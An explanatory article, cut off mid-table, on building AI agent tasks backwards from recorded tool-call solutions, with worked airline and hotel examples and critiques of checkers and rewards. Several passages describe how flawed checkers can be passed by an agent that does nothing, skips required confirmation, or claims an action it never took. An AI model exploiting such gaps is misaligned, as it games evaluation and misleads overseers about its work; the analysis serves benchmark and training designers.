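# Agent tasks built backwards from a known solution: how they are made, what the method guarantees, and what agents can exploit

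## What it means to build a task backwards

Reverse construction is a way of making tasks for AI agents in which developers produce a working solution first and then write a problem to fit it. An AI agent is a language model that acts in software by calling functions, editing files or clicking through a website, and uses the result of each action to choose the next. Developers want thousands of tasks for training and testing agents, each with a reliable way to tell success from failure. Starting from the solution gives them at least one sequence of actions that works. It does not guarantee that the written problem matches those actions, and much of the trouble with these tasks comes from mismatches between the two.

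An agent task has four parts: a starting state, an instruction, a set of available actions and a checker. The environment is the software that holds the state and responds to the actions. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) includes an environment for an imaginary airline, with 500 users, 300 flights, 2,000 reservations and tools for reading and changing the records.

In the starting state of the toy database, Dana Ruiz (user ID druiz41) holds reservation R7K2, one seat on flight 210 from Denver to Boston on 14 May, which cost her $240. Her profile lists a credit card and a gift card. Three flights with free seats cover the same route on 15 May: flight 318 in the morning at $260, flight 344 in the afternoon at $260 and flight 352 in the evening at $310. Three of the agent's four tools, `get_user`, `get_reservation` and `search_flights`, only read the database. The fourth, `change_flight`,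 writes to it. The instruction is the text given to the agent that describes what Dana wants, and the checker is the program or model that determines whether the agent delivered it. A trajectory is the ordered record of the agent's actions and the environment's replies.

### Starting from the request

The obvious procedure is forward construction, in which an author writes the task and then looks for a solution. For example, the author imagines a passenger who needs to leave a day later, writes her request, works out which tool calls would satisfy it, runs them and stores the outcome for the checker.

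Yao and colleagues worked in this order. They designed the database, tools and airline rules by hand and had GPT-4 write code to fill in the records. For each task, they drafted an instruction, let an agent attempt it, read the trajectory and reworded the instruction, repeating this until they were certain that only one outcome was possible. If a draft left out the preferred payment method, for example, the agent might charge different cards on different runs. They ran each retail task more than 40 times to look for remaining problems. They ended up with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

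Even so, *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports faults in 25 of the 50 airline tasks. Nine conflicted with the airline's own policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Averaged over 13 agents, the chance of solving a task on all five of five tries rose from 20.8% to 40.0% once the faulty tasks were left out.

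A language model can take over the writing, which removes most of the labour, but it may invent requests for things a website does not have. *SynWeaver* (2026), a pipeline for making web tasks, has a step to repair such requests, illustrated with a task about a customer review that did not exist. Grading is harder still. Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin (2026) point out in *AutoGym* that if nobody specified a solution, somebody has to infer the right outcome afterwards. That means either paying human annotators or using another language model as a judge, and such judges score inconsistently and favour answers for their position or length. Some human grading is practical for a benchmark of 50 tasks, but not for a training run, which needs a verdict on every one of many thousands of attempts.

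### Starting from the solution

Reverse construction avoids the missing review and the missing answer by changing the order of work. To make Dana's task this way, a program picks her record and runs four calls:

1. `get_user("druiz41")` returns her name, her reservation number and her two payment methods.
2. `get_reservation("R7K2")` returns flight 210, Denver to Boston, 14 May, $240.
3. `search_flights("Denver", "Boston", "15 May")` returns flights 318, 344 and 352 with their prices.
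4. `change_flight("R7K2", "318", "credit_card")` moves the booking to flight 318 and charges the card $20.

All four calls succeed, so the program saves a copy of the database, with Dana on flight 318 and $20 on her card, as the target state. A language model receives the trajectory and writes a request that these calls would satisfy: "I'm Dana Ruiz. Please move my Denver to Boston trip from 14 May to 15 May, on the cheapest flight, and put any difference on my credit card." The task is now complete, with the four calls as the reference solution (many papers say "gold") and the saved database as the answer.

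*ToolSpace* (Dong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) follows the same plan in a full-scale pipeline. It collected more than 200,000 recorded interactions between agents and tools and used fixed rules to work out which calls had supplied or enabled which others. A program then followed these links, executing each call as it went and backing up whenever one failed. A language model used each surviving chain to write a set of checks and a request that gave no tool names or order of steps. Finally, the program reran each chain from the beginning and discarded any sample that failed any of its own checks.

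Other methods leave even more of the task until later. In *Procedural Environment Generation for Tool-Use Agents* (2025), a program first samples a set of tool calls, specifying only which output feeds which input, before the environment has any contents. It then fills in the values, and a model writes the instruction last. Low cost is also part of the appeal. *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026), which builds customer-service tests from sampled tool sequences, puts the cost of generating and checking a task at about $2.50.

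Names for all this vary. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, sort task synthesis into three types:

- **Resource transformation** alters material that already exists, for instance by masking an answer in a text or by prompting a model to write new tasks from old ones.
- **Reverse synthesis** has an agent explore an environment first, after which a model writes instructions from what the agent saw or did. OS-Genesis, which derives instructions from steps taken inside apps, is one of the survey's examples.
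- **Structure-based synthesis** begins with an explicit structure, such as a graph of tools or of facts, and builds tasks from paths through it.

Reverse construction is broader than the survey's reverse synthesis. It also includes executing a path through a graph of tools and then putting that path into words as a task, since this too produces the solution before the problem. The survey classifies this method under structure.

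### Checking against a reference

A reference solution can support two different kinds of checker. A final-state check, which Yao and colleagues use, compares the environment at the end of an attempt with the target state. Their agent may look up anything in any order, and it passes if the final database is identical to the target and its messages contain any figures the customer asked for. Sequence matching compares the agent's calls with those of the reference solution. For Dana's task, it would check for the same four tools with the same arguments, perhaps in the same order. It has the advantage of working for pure lookups, which don't change the database, but it fails every agent that solves the task another way.

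Final-state checks can also miss failures. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could process a return without asking the customer to confirm it, which breaks the shop's policy, and still earn the reward. When the right response is to refuse a request, the target state equals the starting state, so an agent that does nothing passes.

Makers therefore often combine evidence. The checks in ToolSpace cover the final state, selected intermediate states and certain fields in the output. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studies how to generate checkers automatically. When both the database and the trajectory bear on a requirement, it relies on the database, because an agent can write that it has cancelled a booking without cancelling it.

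### What the makers can be sure of

A task built backwards has a starting state *s*₀, recorded actions *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, and a target state *s*\*. Reverse construction guarantees that running *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ in order from *s*₀ ends in *s*\*, and that the checker accepts the result. Dong and colleagues' rule for keeping a sample has the same form, but uses a set of checks instead of a single comparison.

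The guarantee depends on the environment responding the same way every time. Yao and colleagues write their tools as deterministic functions. Dong and colleagues replay saved results for tools such as web search instead of calling the live service again, so their guarantee covers only the recorded results, and a live website may have changed since.

The instruction does not occur anywhere in the statement. Replace Dana's request with a recipe for soup, and the replay still succeeds.

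An older use of the same idea, from robotics, shows when this omission is harmless. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) train agents that receive no reward until they reach a goal, which they almost never do early in training. They give the example of a hockey player whose shot misses to the right of the net. The miss teaches the player very little about hitting that net, but the same shot would have been perfect if the net had been further to the right. Their method stores each episode with its original goal and again with a goal the agent actually reached, which in the simplest version is the final state. This is valid because the goal affects which actions the agent chooses but not how the world responds to them.

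Hindsight relabelling improved results on a puzzle in which the agent must turn one random string of bits into another by flipping one bit at a time. A standard learning algorithm solved it for strings of up to 13 bits, and the same algorithm with relabelling solved it for strings of up to 50 bits.

The method assumes that for any state, it is easy to find a goal that the state satisfies. This is trivial for a puck because the goal is a position, so the relabelled goal is the puck's final position and matches the outcome exactly. The goal of an agent task, however, is a few sentences of English, which can leave out information the solver needs or allow outcomes the makers never considered.

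### Four things that do not follow

An agent can't carry out Dana's request as the model wrote it. `get_user` takes a user ID, but the request gives only a name, and no tool looks up an ID by name. Without the ID, the agent can't find the reservation number or the card. The program that ran the four calls took the ID straight from the database, so replaying those calls always succeeds. The guarantee therefore doesn't show that the instruction contains enough information to complete the task.

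Dong and colleagues guard against such cases by requiring that every argument in the chain be traceable to the instruction, the starting state or an earlier output. This rule would still allow Dana's ID, which is in the starting state, even if the agent had no way to read it. Noronha and colleagues set a stricter condition, under which the instruction and the part of the environment the agent can access must together contain enough information to satisfy the checker. Replaying the solution isn't enough to verify this. Keren and colleagues note that, in their own rule-based checks, successful execution of the calls doesn't establish that the instruction is sufficient, so they also have an agent attempt each task.

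Suppose the makers add the ID. The task is now solvable, but the grading is unfair. Flights 318 and 344 both cost $260, so an agent that books 344, the afternoon flight, has done what Dana asked. It fails anyway because its final database differs from the target, which uses flight 318 only because the program found it first in the list. The guarantee does not show that **only one outcome satisfies the instruction**. Once they notice the problem, the makers can easily fix it by raising the price of flight 344, having Dana ask for the morning, or letting the checker accept either booking. Noronha and colleagues run a separate validation pass to look for "another equally defensible outcome".

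Tasks that did not start from a synthetic trajectory can also have tests that reject valid solutions. SWE-bench is a collection of programming tasks taken from real bug reports, each with a known fix and a set of tests. According to Zhang and colleagues, 93 developers screened 1,699 of these tasks and flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject a valid solution.

Sometimes an agent should ask for clarification before acting on a request. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a benchmark in which 45 of 201 tasks are ambiguous. In one, a user asks the agent to forward "Alice's Q3 Plan email", but the mailbox holds two messages from Alice with that subject. The benchmark counts forwarding either one without asking as an unauthorised action. If a pipeline had recorded a program forwarding one of the two messages and then written the request from that recording, its final-state check would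 reward an agent for guessing correctly.

The target can also be wrong. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports a case from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, in which a customer cancels two flight reservations and asks for the total cost of the other upcoming flights. The two that remain cost $402 and $306, and the agent answered $708. The checker required "1628", a sum that included the reservations the customer had asked to cancel. Replaying a reference solution cannot expose this kind of mistake, because it tests only whether the solution reaches the target.

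The guarantee also does not show that **the recorded steps are necessary**. If Dana's request includes her ID, her task takes only three calls. The agent can skip `get_reservation` because `get_user` supplies the reservation number and the request names the route and date. A final-state check passes this shorter attempt, but sequence matching fails it. A check on intermediate states may also fail an agent that takes different steps.

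This affects claims about difficulty, because makers often lengthen the chain to make a task harder. Dong and colleagues did this when they extended AutomationBench, a test of office workflows. Models averaged between 56 and 61 tool calls on their version, against 27 to 44 on the original. The increase suggests that much of the added length is needed to complete the tasks, though agents also make extra calls when they lose track of the task.

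Last, the guarantee does not show that **anyone would ask for the task**. The program could pick a different chain that searches the flights on 15 May, moves Dana to flight 352, reads her reservation and moves her back to flight 210. Every call works, and a language model can write a request in which Dana wants to switch to the evening flight, have her booking looked up and then return to her original flight. If the refund cancels the charge in the records, the target state is also identical to the starting state, so an agent that does nothing passes.

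Real pipelines produce milder versions. One example, from *Procedural Environment Generation for Tool-Use Agents*, is a question about the combined price of two items in an Amazon cart, where the items are identified by how recently the shopper added them and priced at the lowest available offer. The question is well formed and has a definite answer, but it is hard to imagine a shopper asking it. Keren and colleagues found that a language model judged only 6.7% of uniformly sampled tool sequences to be plausible. Features like these are artefacts, meaning that they come from how a task was made and not from the problem it represents.

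Dong and colleagues try to keep chains realistic by choosing each call with probability proportional to how often it followed the previous one in their records. The recorded executions are largely real, but one of the main sources, a set of 1.5 million trajectories, consists of responses to synthetic instructions, so the frequencies there partly reflect the kinds of requests models generate. For the two benchmarks they built, three experts read every candidate task, and only tasks approved by at least two were kept.

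### How tasks become training

Developers train models on such tasks in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate recorded trajectories. Training makes the next recorded call more probable, given Dana's request and everything returned so far. The trajectory can be the reference solution itself or a fresh attempt by a stronger model. Dong and colleagues take fresh attempts from Kimi K3, a large open-weight model, and keep those that pass the checks, which yields 34,376 training samples. This filter usefully removes a task with a missing user ID, because the stronger model cannot solve it either. But the learner then sees only successes, and *LOGIGEN* (2026) objects that such data contain too few cases where a policy forbids the action and the agent must find another way.

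In reinforcement learning the model makes its own attempts, and the checker's verdict serves as the reward. Dong and colleagues give 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The model tries each task 16 times, and each attempt then receives a score relative to its group:

score = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Training strengthens whatever the model did in attempts with positive scores and weakens what it did in the others. If two of the 16 attempts pass, each success scores about +2.6 and each failure about −0.4. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. For this reason, Dong and colleagues kept only the tasks that their 35-billion-parameter model solved once or twice in 16 attempts, which left 653.

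Fine-tuning raised that model's average over seven tool-use benchmarks from 23.0 to 41.0, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 43.2, so training on imperfect tasks can evidently still help a good deal.

Selecting tasks by a low pass rate is risky, however, when more than one outcome satisfies the instruction. If Dana had eight equally cheap flights to choose from and the checker accepted only one, a model that followed her instruction correctly and picked among the eight at random would pass about twice in 16 attempts. The filter would keep the task as suitably hard, and training would then push the model away from the 14 or so correct bookings that the checker rejected.

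## AgentScaler and EnvFactory: training tasks from walks through a graph of tools

Building a task backwards requires working sequences of tool calls. These often come from a graph of tools, in which an arrow from one tool to another means that the first tool's output can serve as the second tool's input. A program follows the arrows, and the sequence of tools it visits becomes the basis for a task. *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling* (Fang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) used such graphs to make training data for AgentScaler, a family of models from Alibaba. *EnvFactory* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changed how the program moves through the graph and how the requests are worded.

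### Drawing the arrows

Five hotel tools are enough to show how this works and where it goes wrong:

| Tool | Needs | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| `search_hotels` | city | hotel ID |
| `list_rooms` | hotel ID, date | offer ID (a room on that night) |
| `list_cards` | email address | card ID |
| `book_room` | offer ID, card ID | booking ID |
| `send_receipt` | booking ID | nothing |

The arrows run from `search_hotels` to `list_rooms` to `book_room` to `send_receipt`, and another runs from `list_cards` to `book_room`.

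Fang and colleagues had more than 30,000 tools, so they had to automate the drawing. They turned each tool's parameters into a vector, a list of numbers that stands for their meaning, and linked tools *i* and *j* whenever

sim(φ(*P*ᵢ), φ(*P*ⱼ)) > τ

Here *P*ᵢ is the parameter list of tool *i*, φ turns it into a vector, sim measures how closely two vectors point the same way, and τ is a threshold. A clustering algorithm then split the graph into more than 1,000 domains, and a language model went through the pairs of tools in each domain to correct the links. The links need some correction because similarity is symmetric, so it can't show whether a link should run from `book_room` to `send_receipt` or the other way. Xu and colleagues get a direction by comparing each output of one tool with each input of another. They also have a language model add and remove links, because a tool such as `delete_all_notes`,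 which takes no input and returns no output, would otherwise have no links.

Matching parameters also produces false arrows. *ToolWeave* (Khandelwal, Punnavajhala and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an arrow from `create_support_ticket`, which returns a `ticket_id`, to `cancel_movie_ticket`, which accepts one. It avoids such arrows by having a language model design the tools with shared identifiers from the start.

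ToolSpace, the pipeline from Dong and colleagues, takes the links in its tool graph from recorded use. A data link requires a value returned by one call to appear in the arguments of the next, excluding common constants such as `limit=10`. A state link means that the second call reads or changes an object that the first call changed, and a retry link means that a different tool succeeded after the first one failed. Dong and colleagues also trained a 35-billion-parameter model on data from altered versions of the pipeline. Its average over five benchmarks fell from 49.1 to 44.4 when the pipeline followed observed links at random, regardless of how common they were. It fell to 42.3 when a language model judged the links instead, which suggests that plausible-looking links are a poor substitute for observed ones.

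### From a walk to a checked task

Fang and colleagues turn a domain's graph into a task in four steps:

1. They fill the domain's database with varied starting contents.
2. A program picks a tool at random and follows arrows until it reaches a maximum length or a tool with no outgoing arrow.
3. For each tool on the path, the pipeline generates arguments, runs the call on the database and records any change.
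4. The pipeline combines the steps into one overall aim for a user.

For example, a walk from `search_hotels` to `list_rooms` might consist of a search for hotels in Lisbon, then a call that uses a hotel ID from the results to list that hotel's rooms for 3 June.

Fang and colleagues use the recording to filter training data, through both a final-state check and sequence matching. A language model plays the user, and an agent serves that user with the tools. The conversation is kept only if it leaves the database in the recorded final state. For tasks that only read the database, the agent must instead make exactly the recorded calls with the recorded arguments. Conversations in which some calls returned errors can still pass, which partly answers the criticism in *LOGIGEN* that agents learn too little from successful paths.

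Fang and colleagues call their method forward because the training trajectories come from new conversations. The tasks still start from a solution, since the tool calls and the target state exist before the user makes a request.

Exact matching does less harm as a filter than it would as a reward. If the filter rejects a good conversation, the work of producing it is wasted, and the data become slightly biased towards conversations in which the agent happens to follow the reference. In reinforcement learning, the same mistake makes the model less likely to repeat a correct solution.

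Training on the surviving conversations raised a 30-billion-parameter model's score from 58.8 to 70.2 on the retail tasks of τ²-bench and from 26.3 to 55.3 on its telecom tasks. The score on the airline tasks rose only from 58.0 to 60.0. The baseline is the same model before training, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the graph walks. On the original τ-bench, the trained model's accuracy still fell as the number of tool calls rose.

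### When a tool needs two earlier outputs

`book_room` requires an offer and a card, but no walk through the hotel graph provides both. A walk from `search_hotels` provides only the offer, and a walk from `list_cards` provides only the card. Running more walks doesn't help, because no arrow connects the two branches before they meet at `book_room`.

A pipeline can hide the gap by copying a card ID straight from the database, as the program in Dana's task did with her user ID. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* (2026) reports that random walks also drift towards a few dominant, simple tools and so produce simple tasks.

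Xu and colleagues repair the walk by looking backwards before they add a tool. A language model first sorts every input into one of two kinds. External inputs, such as a city, are things a user could supply. Internal inputs, such as a hotel ID, are things a user is unlikely to know. An input needs no further work if it is optional, if it is external, or if a tool already in the chain returns it. Otherwise the program picks a tool that returns the missing input and examines that tool's own inputs in the same way. For `book_room`, it proceeds as follows:

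1. The offer ID is internal and has no source yet, so the program selects `list_rooms`.
2. `list_rooms` needs a date, which the user can give, and a hotel ID, which the user can't. The program selects `search_hotels`, which needs only a city.
3. The card ID is internal and has no source yet, so the program selects `list_cards`, which needs only an email address.
4. Every input now has a source, and the four tools can run in the order `search_hotels`, `list_rooms`, `list_cards`, `book_room`.

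The program can then move forward along an arrow, here to `send_receipt`, and repeat the procedure.

This repair can still leave inputs missing, because the backward search stops after three levels, and if no linked tool returns a missing input, the published algorithm skips that input and keeps the tool anyway. A complete chain can also be pointless, a problem Keren and colleagues encountered in the sampled sequences used to build their customer-service benchmark. Khandelwal and colleagues address it by having one model write a goal for each chain and another score how well the goal fits the chain.

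EnvFactory can use an imperfect chain of tools because the chain only guides the writing of the task. A language model invents a user, a situation and database contents that fit the chain. The pipeline then divides the chain into conversation turns of one to five tools each and writes a request for each turn. An agent attempts the requests several times. The pipeline selects the best attempt, removes unnecessary calls and uses the result, rather than the original chain, as the reference solution.

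The makers therefore no longer know that the sampled chain solves the task, but they know that an agent produced the reference from the request as worded, with a simulated user available to answer questions. This user knows only external inputs, so it can't supply a hotel ID that no real customer would remember. However, the choice of the best attempt is a judgement that may be wrong.

### Requests that read like a list of steps

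Given the four-call chain, a language model might write this request: "Search for hotels in Lisbon, list the rooms at the first one for 3 June, look up the cards saved under mara@example.com, and book the cheapest room with the Visa." The request lists every call in order, so the agent only has to translate each clause into a call and gets very little practice at planning.

Reverse construction leads to over-specified requests of this kind because the model writing the request can see the calls, and a request that mentions all of them is most likely to pass later checks. Xu and colleagues attribute the habit in earlier pipelines to the wish for high pass rates. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *ToolLoop* that filtering can make it worse, since a pipeline that discards every failed sample can end up favouring overly explicit requests. Their pipeline sends a failed sample back to the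 model with a description of the fault, up to three times, before discarding it. But they also require each request to imply exactly the chosen calls and to supply everything those calls need, which encourages explicit requests.

EnvFactory rewrites its requests with four operations:

- **Implicit reference** replaces identifiers with references to the context and leaves out details that the agent can work out. "The first one" might become "the hotel you found earlier".
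- **Action compression** removes steps that follow from the others. Nobody booking a room needs to ask for a list of rooms first.
- **Ambiguity introduction** makes a reference reasonably vague. "The Visa" might become "my card", even if the records hold two.
- **Goal expansion** adds a related aim, such as sending the receipt.

*Emerging from Ground* (Xiong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a substitution much like the first operation, replacing an identifier such as "ID 123" with "that order".

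The last two operations change the task as well as its wording. The original four calls don't send a receipt, and they use a card that the request no longer specifies. A reference recorded before the rewriting would be incomplete or arbitrary, so it matters that EnvFactory finds its reference afterwards.

Xu and colleagues tested the rewriting by fine-tuning models of three sizes on 250 trajectories with the rewriting and, separately, on 250 without it. They scored the models on the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used test of tool calling.

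| Model size (parameters) | Without rewriting | With rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 21.25 | 22.12 |
| 4 billion | 40.88 | 41.25 |
| 8 billion | 43.00 | 44.00 |

Gains this small are weak evidence that rewriting helps. Scores in each of the test's four categories move in half-point steps, which suggests 200 tasks per category and 800 in all. If so, the gains amount to seven, three and eight tasks. If rewriting had changed the outcomes of just 50 tasks, each for better or worse at random, a net difference of about seven would be unsurprising. All three differences favour rewriting, but that would happen about one time in eight even if rewriting made no difference.

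The detailed results don't support the explanation much either. Xu and colleagues write that rewriting helps most when a request lacks a needed function or parameter. For the 8-billion-parameter model, scores in those two categories rose by 0 and 0.5 points, while scores on ordinary tasks rose by 3.5. For the 4-billion-parameter model, scores on ordinary tasks fell by 2.5. Rewriting also adds goals, so any real benefit could come from longer trajectories instead of more natural language. The experiment used only supervised fine-tuning, although their complaint about over-specified requests was largely about reinforcement learning.

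ToolSpace addresses the problem in the first draft of the request by forbidding tool names and call order. Leaving out the names is easier, but the request can still dictate the calls. For example, "Find a hotel in Lisbon, see which rooms it has on 3 June, check which cards I have saved and book one" dictates four calls without naming a tool. Leaving out the order as well encourages the writer to describe the outcome: "Book me the cheapest room at the Aurora in Lisbon for 3 June, on my card." The agent then has to work out that it needs a hotel ID, an offer and a card, and that it can look up the card at any point before booking.

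Withholding the steps can turn an over-specified task into an unfair one. If the customer has two cards and the checker accepts only one, the agent can't tell from the shorter request which card to use.

### Rewarding the steps, the result or both

The free position of the card lookup causes trouble for any checker that compares an agent's calls with a reference. Xu and colleagues' reward for reinforcement learning combines sequence matching with a final-state check:

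*R* = α*R*(sequence) + (1 − α)*R*(state) − γ*P*(length)

The first term measures how well the calls match the reference, from 0 to 1. The second measures whether the final databases agree, and the third penalises needlessly long attempts. The weight α balances the first two terms, and γ sets the strength of the length penalty. The pipeline also masks arguments that don't affect correctness, so an agent doesn't lose credit over them.

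Suppose, for illustration, that the sequence score is the share of reference calls the agent makes in the same position, that the state score is 1 or 0, and that no attempt incurs a length penalty. Two attempts at the booking and two at a simple question about free rooms would then score as follows:

| Attempt | Sequence score | State score | Even mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking: right room, but looks up the card first | 0.25 | 1 | 0.625 |
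| Booking: same order as the reference, but wrong room | 0.75 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Question: makes the two reference lookups | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Question: makes no calls at all | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The sequence score alone ranks the wrong booking above the right one. The state score alone gives the same result for an agent that looked up the answer and one that did nothing. EnvFactory treats each turn of a conversation as a separate training sample, so the state score has this problem on every turn that only involves a lookup. Weighting the two scores equally ranks both pairs correctly.

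Xu and colleagues tried α at 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1 and measured accuracy on BFCL. The even mix scored highest, at 41.38%, and either reward alone scored lower. This matches the multi-turn score they report for a 4-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning alone, up from 33.50% before training. The two rewards complement each other on this benchmark, but 0.5 may not be the best weight elsewhere, since the best balance should depend on how many tasks only read data and how many allow tool calls in several orders.

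Mixing also reduces the penalty on valid alternatives without removing it. EnvFactory samples eight attempts per task and compares each attempt's reward with the group mean. If five attempts follow the reference order and earn 1, while the other three look up the card first and earn 0.625, the mean is about 0.86. Training then makes the three lower-scoring attempts less likely, even though their bookings are correct.

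*TIER* (Kulkarni, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared rewards on tasks that need one to six linked calls, using the same 8-billion-parameter model throughout. When rewarded for correct format and a correct final answer, the model reached 94% accuracy on one-call tasks and about 1% on two-call tasks. Before training, it had solved none of the longer tasks, so most groups of attempts probably contained only failures and gave the model nothing to learn from. When rewarded for resembling a reference trajectory, it did better on tasks with two to four calls, reaching 24% on four, but scored zero on five and six.

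Kulkarni and colleagues attribute that last result to the penalty for valid alternatives, but their further tests weaken this explanation. A reward that checked tool names, parameters and the final answer, with no reference trajectory, produced almost the same pattern, with 22% accuracy on four calls and zero on five and six. Accuracy stayed at 90% or above at every length only when the reward also gave credit for calls that ran without error. The penalty is real, as the hotel example shows, but in this experiment the lack of credit for successful execution seems to have mattered at least as much.

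### Tasks with loops and branches

A walk produces a fixed list of calls, but some requests don't correspond to any fixed list. To find the cheapest room in Lisbon on 3 June, an agent must call `list_rooms` once for every hotel that the search returns. To book a room only if it costs less than €150, the agent must read the price and then decide. A recording of one run contains only the branch that the run took, so a request written from the recording would tend to leave out the condition.

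*Agent-World* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), an earlier project with the same first author as ToolSpace, uses two methods to cover both kinds of task. The first is a walk through a graph that links every tool to every other. A link has weight 3 if the second tool strictly needs the first one's output, 2 if it could get the input elsewhere, and 1 if the tools are independent. The walk is more likely to follow heavier links. On the hotel graph, the weight-1 links would let a walk go from `list_rooms` to `list_cards` and then to `book_room`, but it might not take that route. The pipeline runs the finished chain and refines the request to fit the data that came back.

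For tasks that need loops and branches, a language model writes a demanding request and then a Python program that solves it by calling the tools. The model corrects the program until it runs, and the program's output becomes the reference answer. The model also writes a second program to check other agents' attempts. This is forward construction, because the request comes first, and it brings back the risk that the reference is wrong. For example, a program that compares prices before tax will still run even if the request asks for the lowest total.

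*Agent-World* guards against such errors by having an agent try each task five times and keeping the task only if at least two attempts succeed. This removes many broken tasks, but it can't catch an error in the reference program if the agent makes the same mistake. It also removes sound tasks that are too hard for that agent.

Khandelwal and colleagues include some of these structures without writing the request first. Their sampler draws from fixed patterns, such as several lookups that feed one action, or a branch in which the next tool depends on the last reply. The pattern contains both branches before anyone writes the goal, so the request can include the condition. A loop whose length depends on the search results still needs something closer to a program.

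## DIVE: questions written from the results of real tool calls

In *DIVE* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a language model researches a topic with real tools and then writes a question whose answer appears in the results. The model chooses each call as it goes, so *DIVE* doesn't need the graph that some other pipelines use to specify in advance which calls can follow which. The tools only look things up or calculate, so there is no changed database to inspect, and the checker compares the agent's final answer with the recorded one.

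### From a topic to a question

Chen and colleagues draw on three collections. The first contains 373 tools. A few are general, such as web search and code execution, and several hundred retrieve or process data on finance, medicine, biology and academic publishing. The second contains about 5,000 seed concepts per domain, such as the cancer drug erlotinib. They supply these concepts because a model that picks its own topics tends to return to the most common ones. The third contains 3,000 tasks from 22 existing benchmarks, without their solutions, as examples of phrasing and structure.

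Each run draws one seed, 15 to 50 tools and three to five example questions. It then repeats two steps three times:

1. A model takes up to six tool-calling steps and adds each call and its result to the evidence.
2. A model writes a question and a short answer from all the evidence so far. In the second and third rounds, it revises the previous question to make it harder.

Claude 4 Sonnet does both jobs. With an invented timber company as the seed, a run might go like this:

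| Round | New evidence | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Revenue of 412 million kroner in 2023 | What was Halvorsen Timber's revenue in 2023? | 412 million kroner |
| 2 | Revenue of 400 million kroner in 2022 | By what percentage did Halvorsen Timber's revenue grow in 2023? | 3% |
| 3 | Joined the Oslo exchange in 2011; chief executive is Ida Moen | Who runs the timber company that joined the Oslo exchange in 2011 and grew its revenue by 3% in 2023? | Ida Moen |

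The last question leaves out the company's name, so an agent has to identify the company before it can find out who runs it.

Chen and colleagues argue that this procedure guarantees a solution because every part of the question comes from the evidence, so some subset of the recorded calls must lead to the answer. But those calls started from the name Halvorsen Timber, so they show only that someone who already knows the company can look up the answer. An agent that sees only the final question has to find the name from a listing year and a growth rate, and perhaps none of its tools can search by either.

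One published example asks for the title of a paper by a Stanford computer scientist. The question identifies the scientist by the last four digits of a researcher ID, exactly 260 publications with at least ten citations each, a most-cited work from 1981, and a total of between 65,000 and 66,000 citations. These are fields from a bibliographic database, and a person looking for the paper would be unlikely to know any of them. The published solution took 50 tool calls.

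### What training on the questions achieved

To make demonstrations, Chen and colleagues had a stronger "teacher" model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, attempt 114,000 questions. They kept the 48,000 trajectories that ended in the recorded answer and used them to fine-tune Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. For reinforcement learning, they had the fine-tuned model try another 38,000 questions eight times each, then trained it on the 3,200 it had solved one to five times. The reward function rewarded correct answers and penalized invalid tool calls.

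Averaged over nine benchmarks, the model's score rose by 16.2 points after fine-tuning and by 22.2 points after both stages. Five of the nine show how uneven the gains were:

| Benchmark | Before training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (general research questions) | 22.4 | 49.3 | 61.2 |
| Finance Agent Benchmark | 2.0 | 28.0 | 34.0 |
| MedAgentBench (medical records) | 38.4 | 50.2 | 57.3 |
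| SWE-bench Verified (bug fixing) | 10.8 | 13.2 | 18.3 |
| Toolathlon (tasks across many applications) | 0.9 | 4.7 | 8.3 |

The two smallest gains were on SWE-bench Verified and Toolathlon, which require agents to change files or the state of applications. Answering DIVE's questions gives agents no practice at this.

Three of the nine benchmarks, GAIA, BrowseComp and Humanity's Last Exam, also supplied example questions for DIVE's third collection, so the model may have learned their style. This doesn't seem to explain the result, because the average gain was 21.8 points on those three benchmarks and 22.4 on the other six.

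Chen and colleagues conclude that variety in the training data matters more than quantity. They fine-tuned the same model on sets that differed in size and in the range of tools. Averaging the ten scores they report for each set (one benchmark has two parts) gives:

| Source of the questions | 12,000 trajectories | 48,000 trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Web search and browsing only | 21.5 | 22.7 |
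| Finance tools | 21.9 | 27.0 |
| Tools from all four specialist domains | 29.9 | 31.8 |

The main comparison is between the four-domain set of 12,000 and the search-only set of 48,000, which differ in the kind of question as well as the number of tools. The finance row is a fairer baseline because its data was made by the same method as the four-domain set. Quadrupling the finance data helped by about five points, but the four-domain set, a quarter the size of the larger finance set, still did better.

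However, the runs on the larger sets may not have used all the data. Every run lasted 300 training steps. If each step processed 64 trajectories, as the main model's batch size implies, a run covered 19,200 trajectories, fewer than half of a 48,000-trajectory set. Unless the training software packed several trajectories into each slot, the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of four times as much data.

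These comparisons also don't isolate the effect of writing the question last. Chen and colleagues include one rival model trained on tasks that start from the request, but its tools were simulated and its data differed in many other ways.

### What a 99.8% pass rate measures

*ToolGrad* (Zhou, Uehara and colleagues, 2025) compares the two orders more directly. Its baseline is the method behind ToolBench, an earlier dataset. In that method, a model invents a request after looking at a sample of APIs, which are functions that web services offer to other programs. An agent then searches for calls that satisfy the request, backing up whenever it reaches a dead end.

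ToolGrad builds a chain of calls first, over ten rounds. In each round, a model receives 50 APIs and proposes up to three that could extend the chain. Agents try them, another model picks the most useful call that succeeded, and a program adds it to the chain. A model then writes a request and a reply to fit the chain.

| | Request first | ToolGrad |
|---|---|---|
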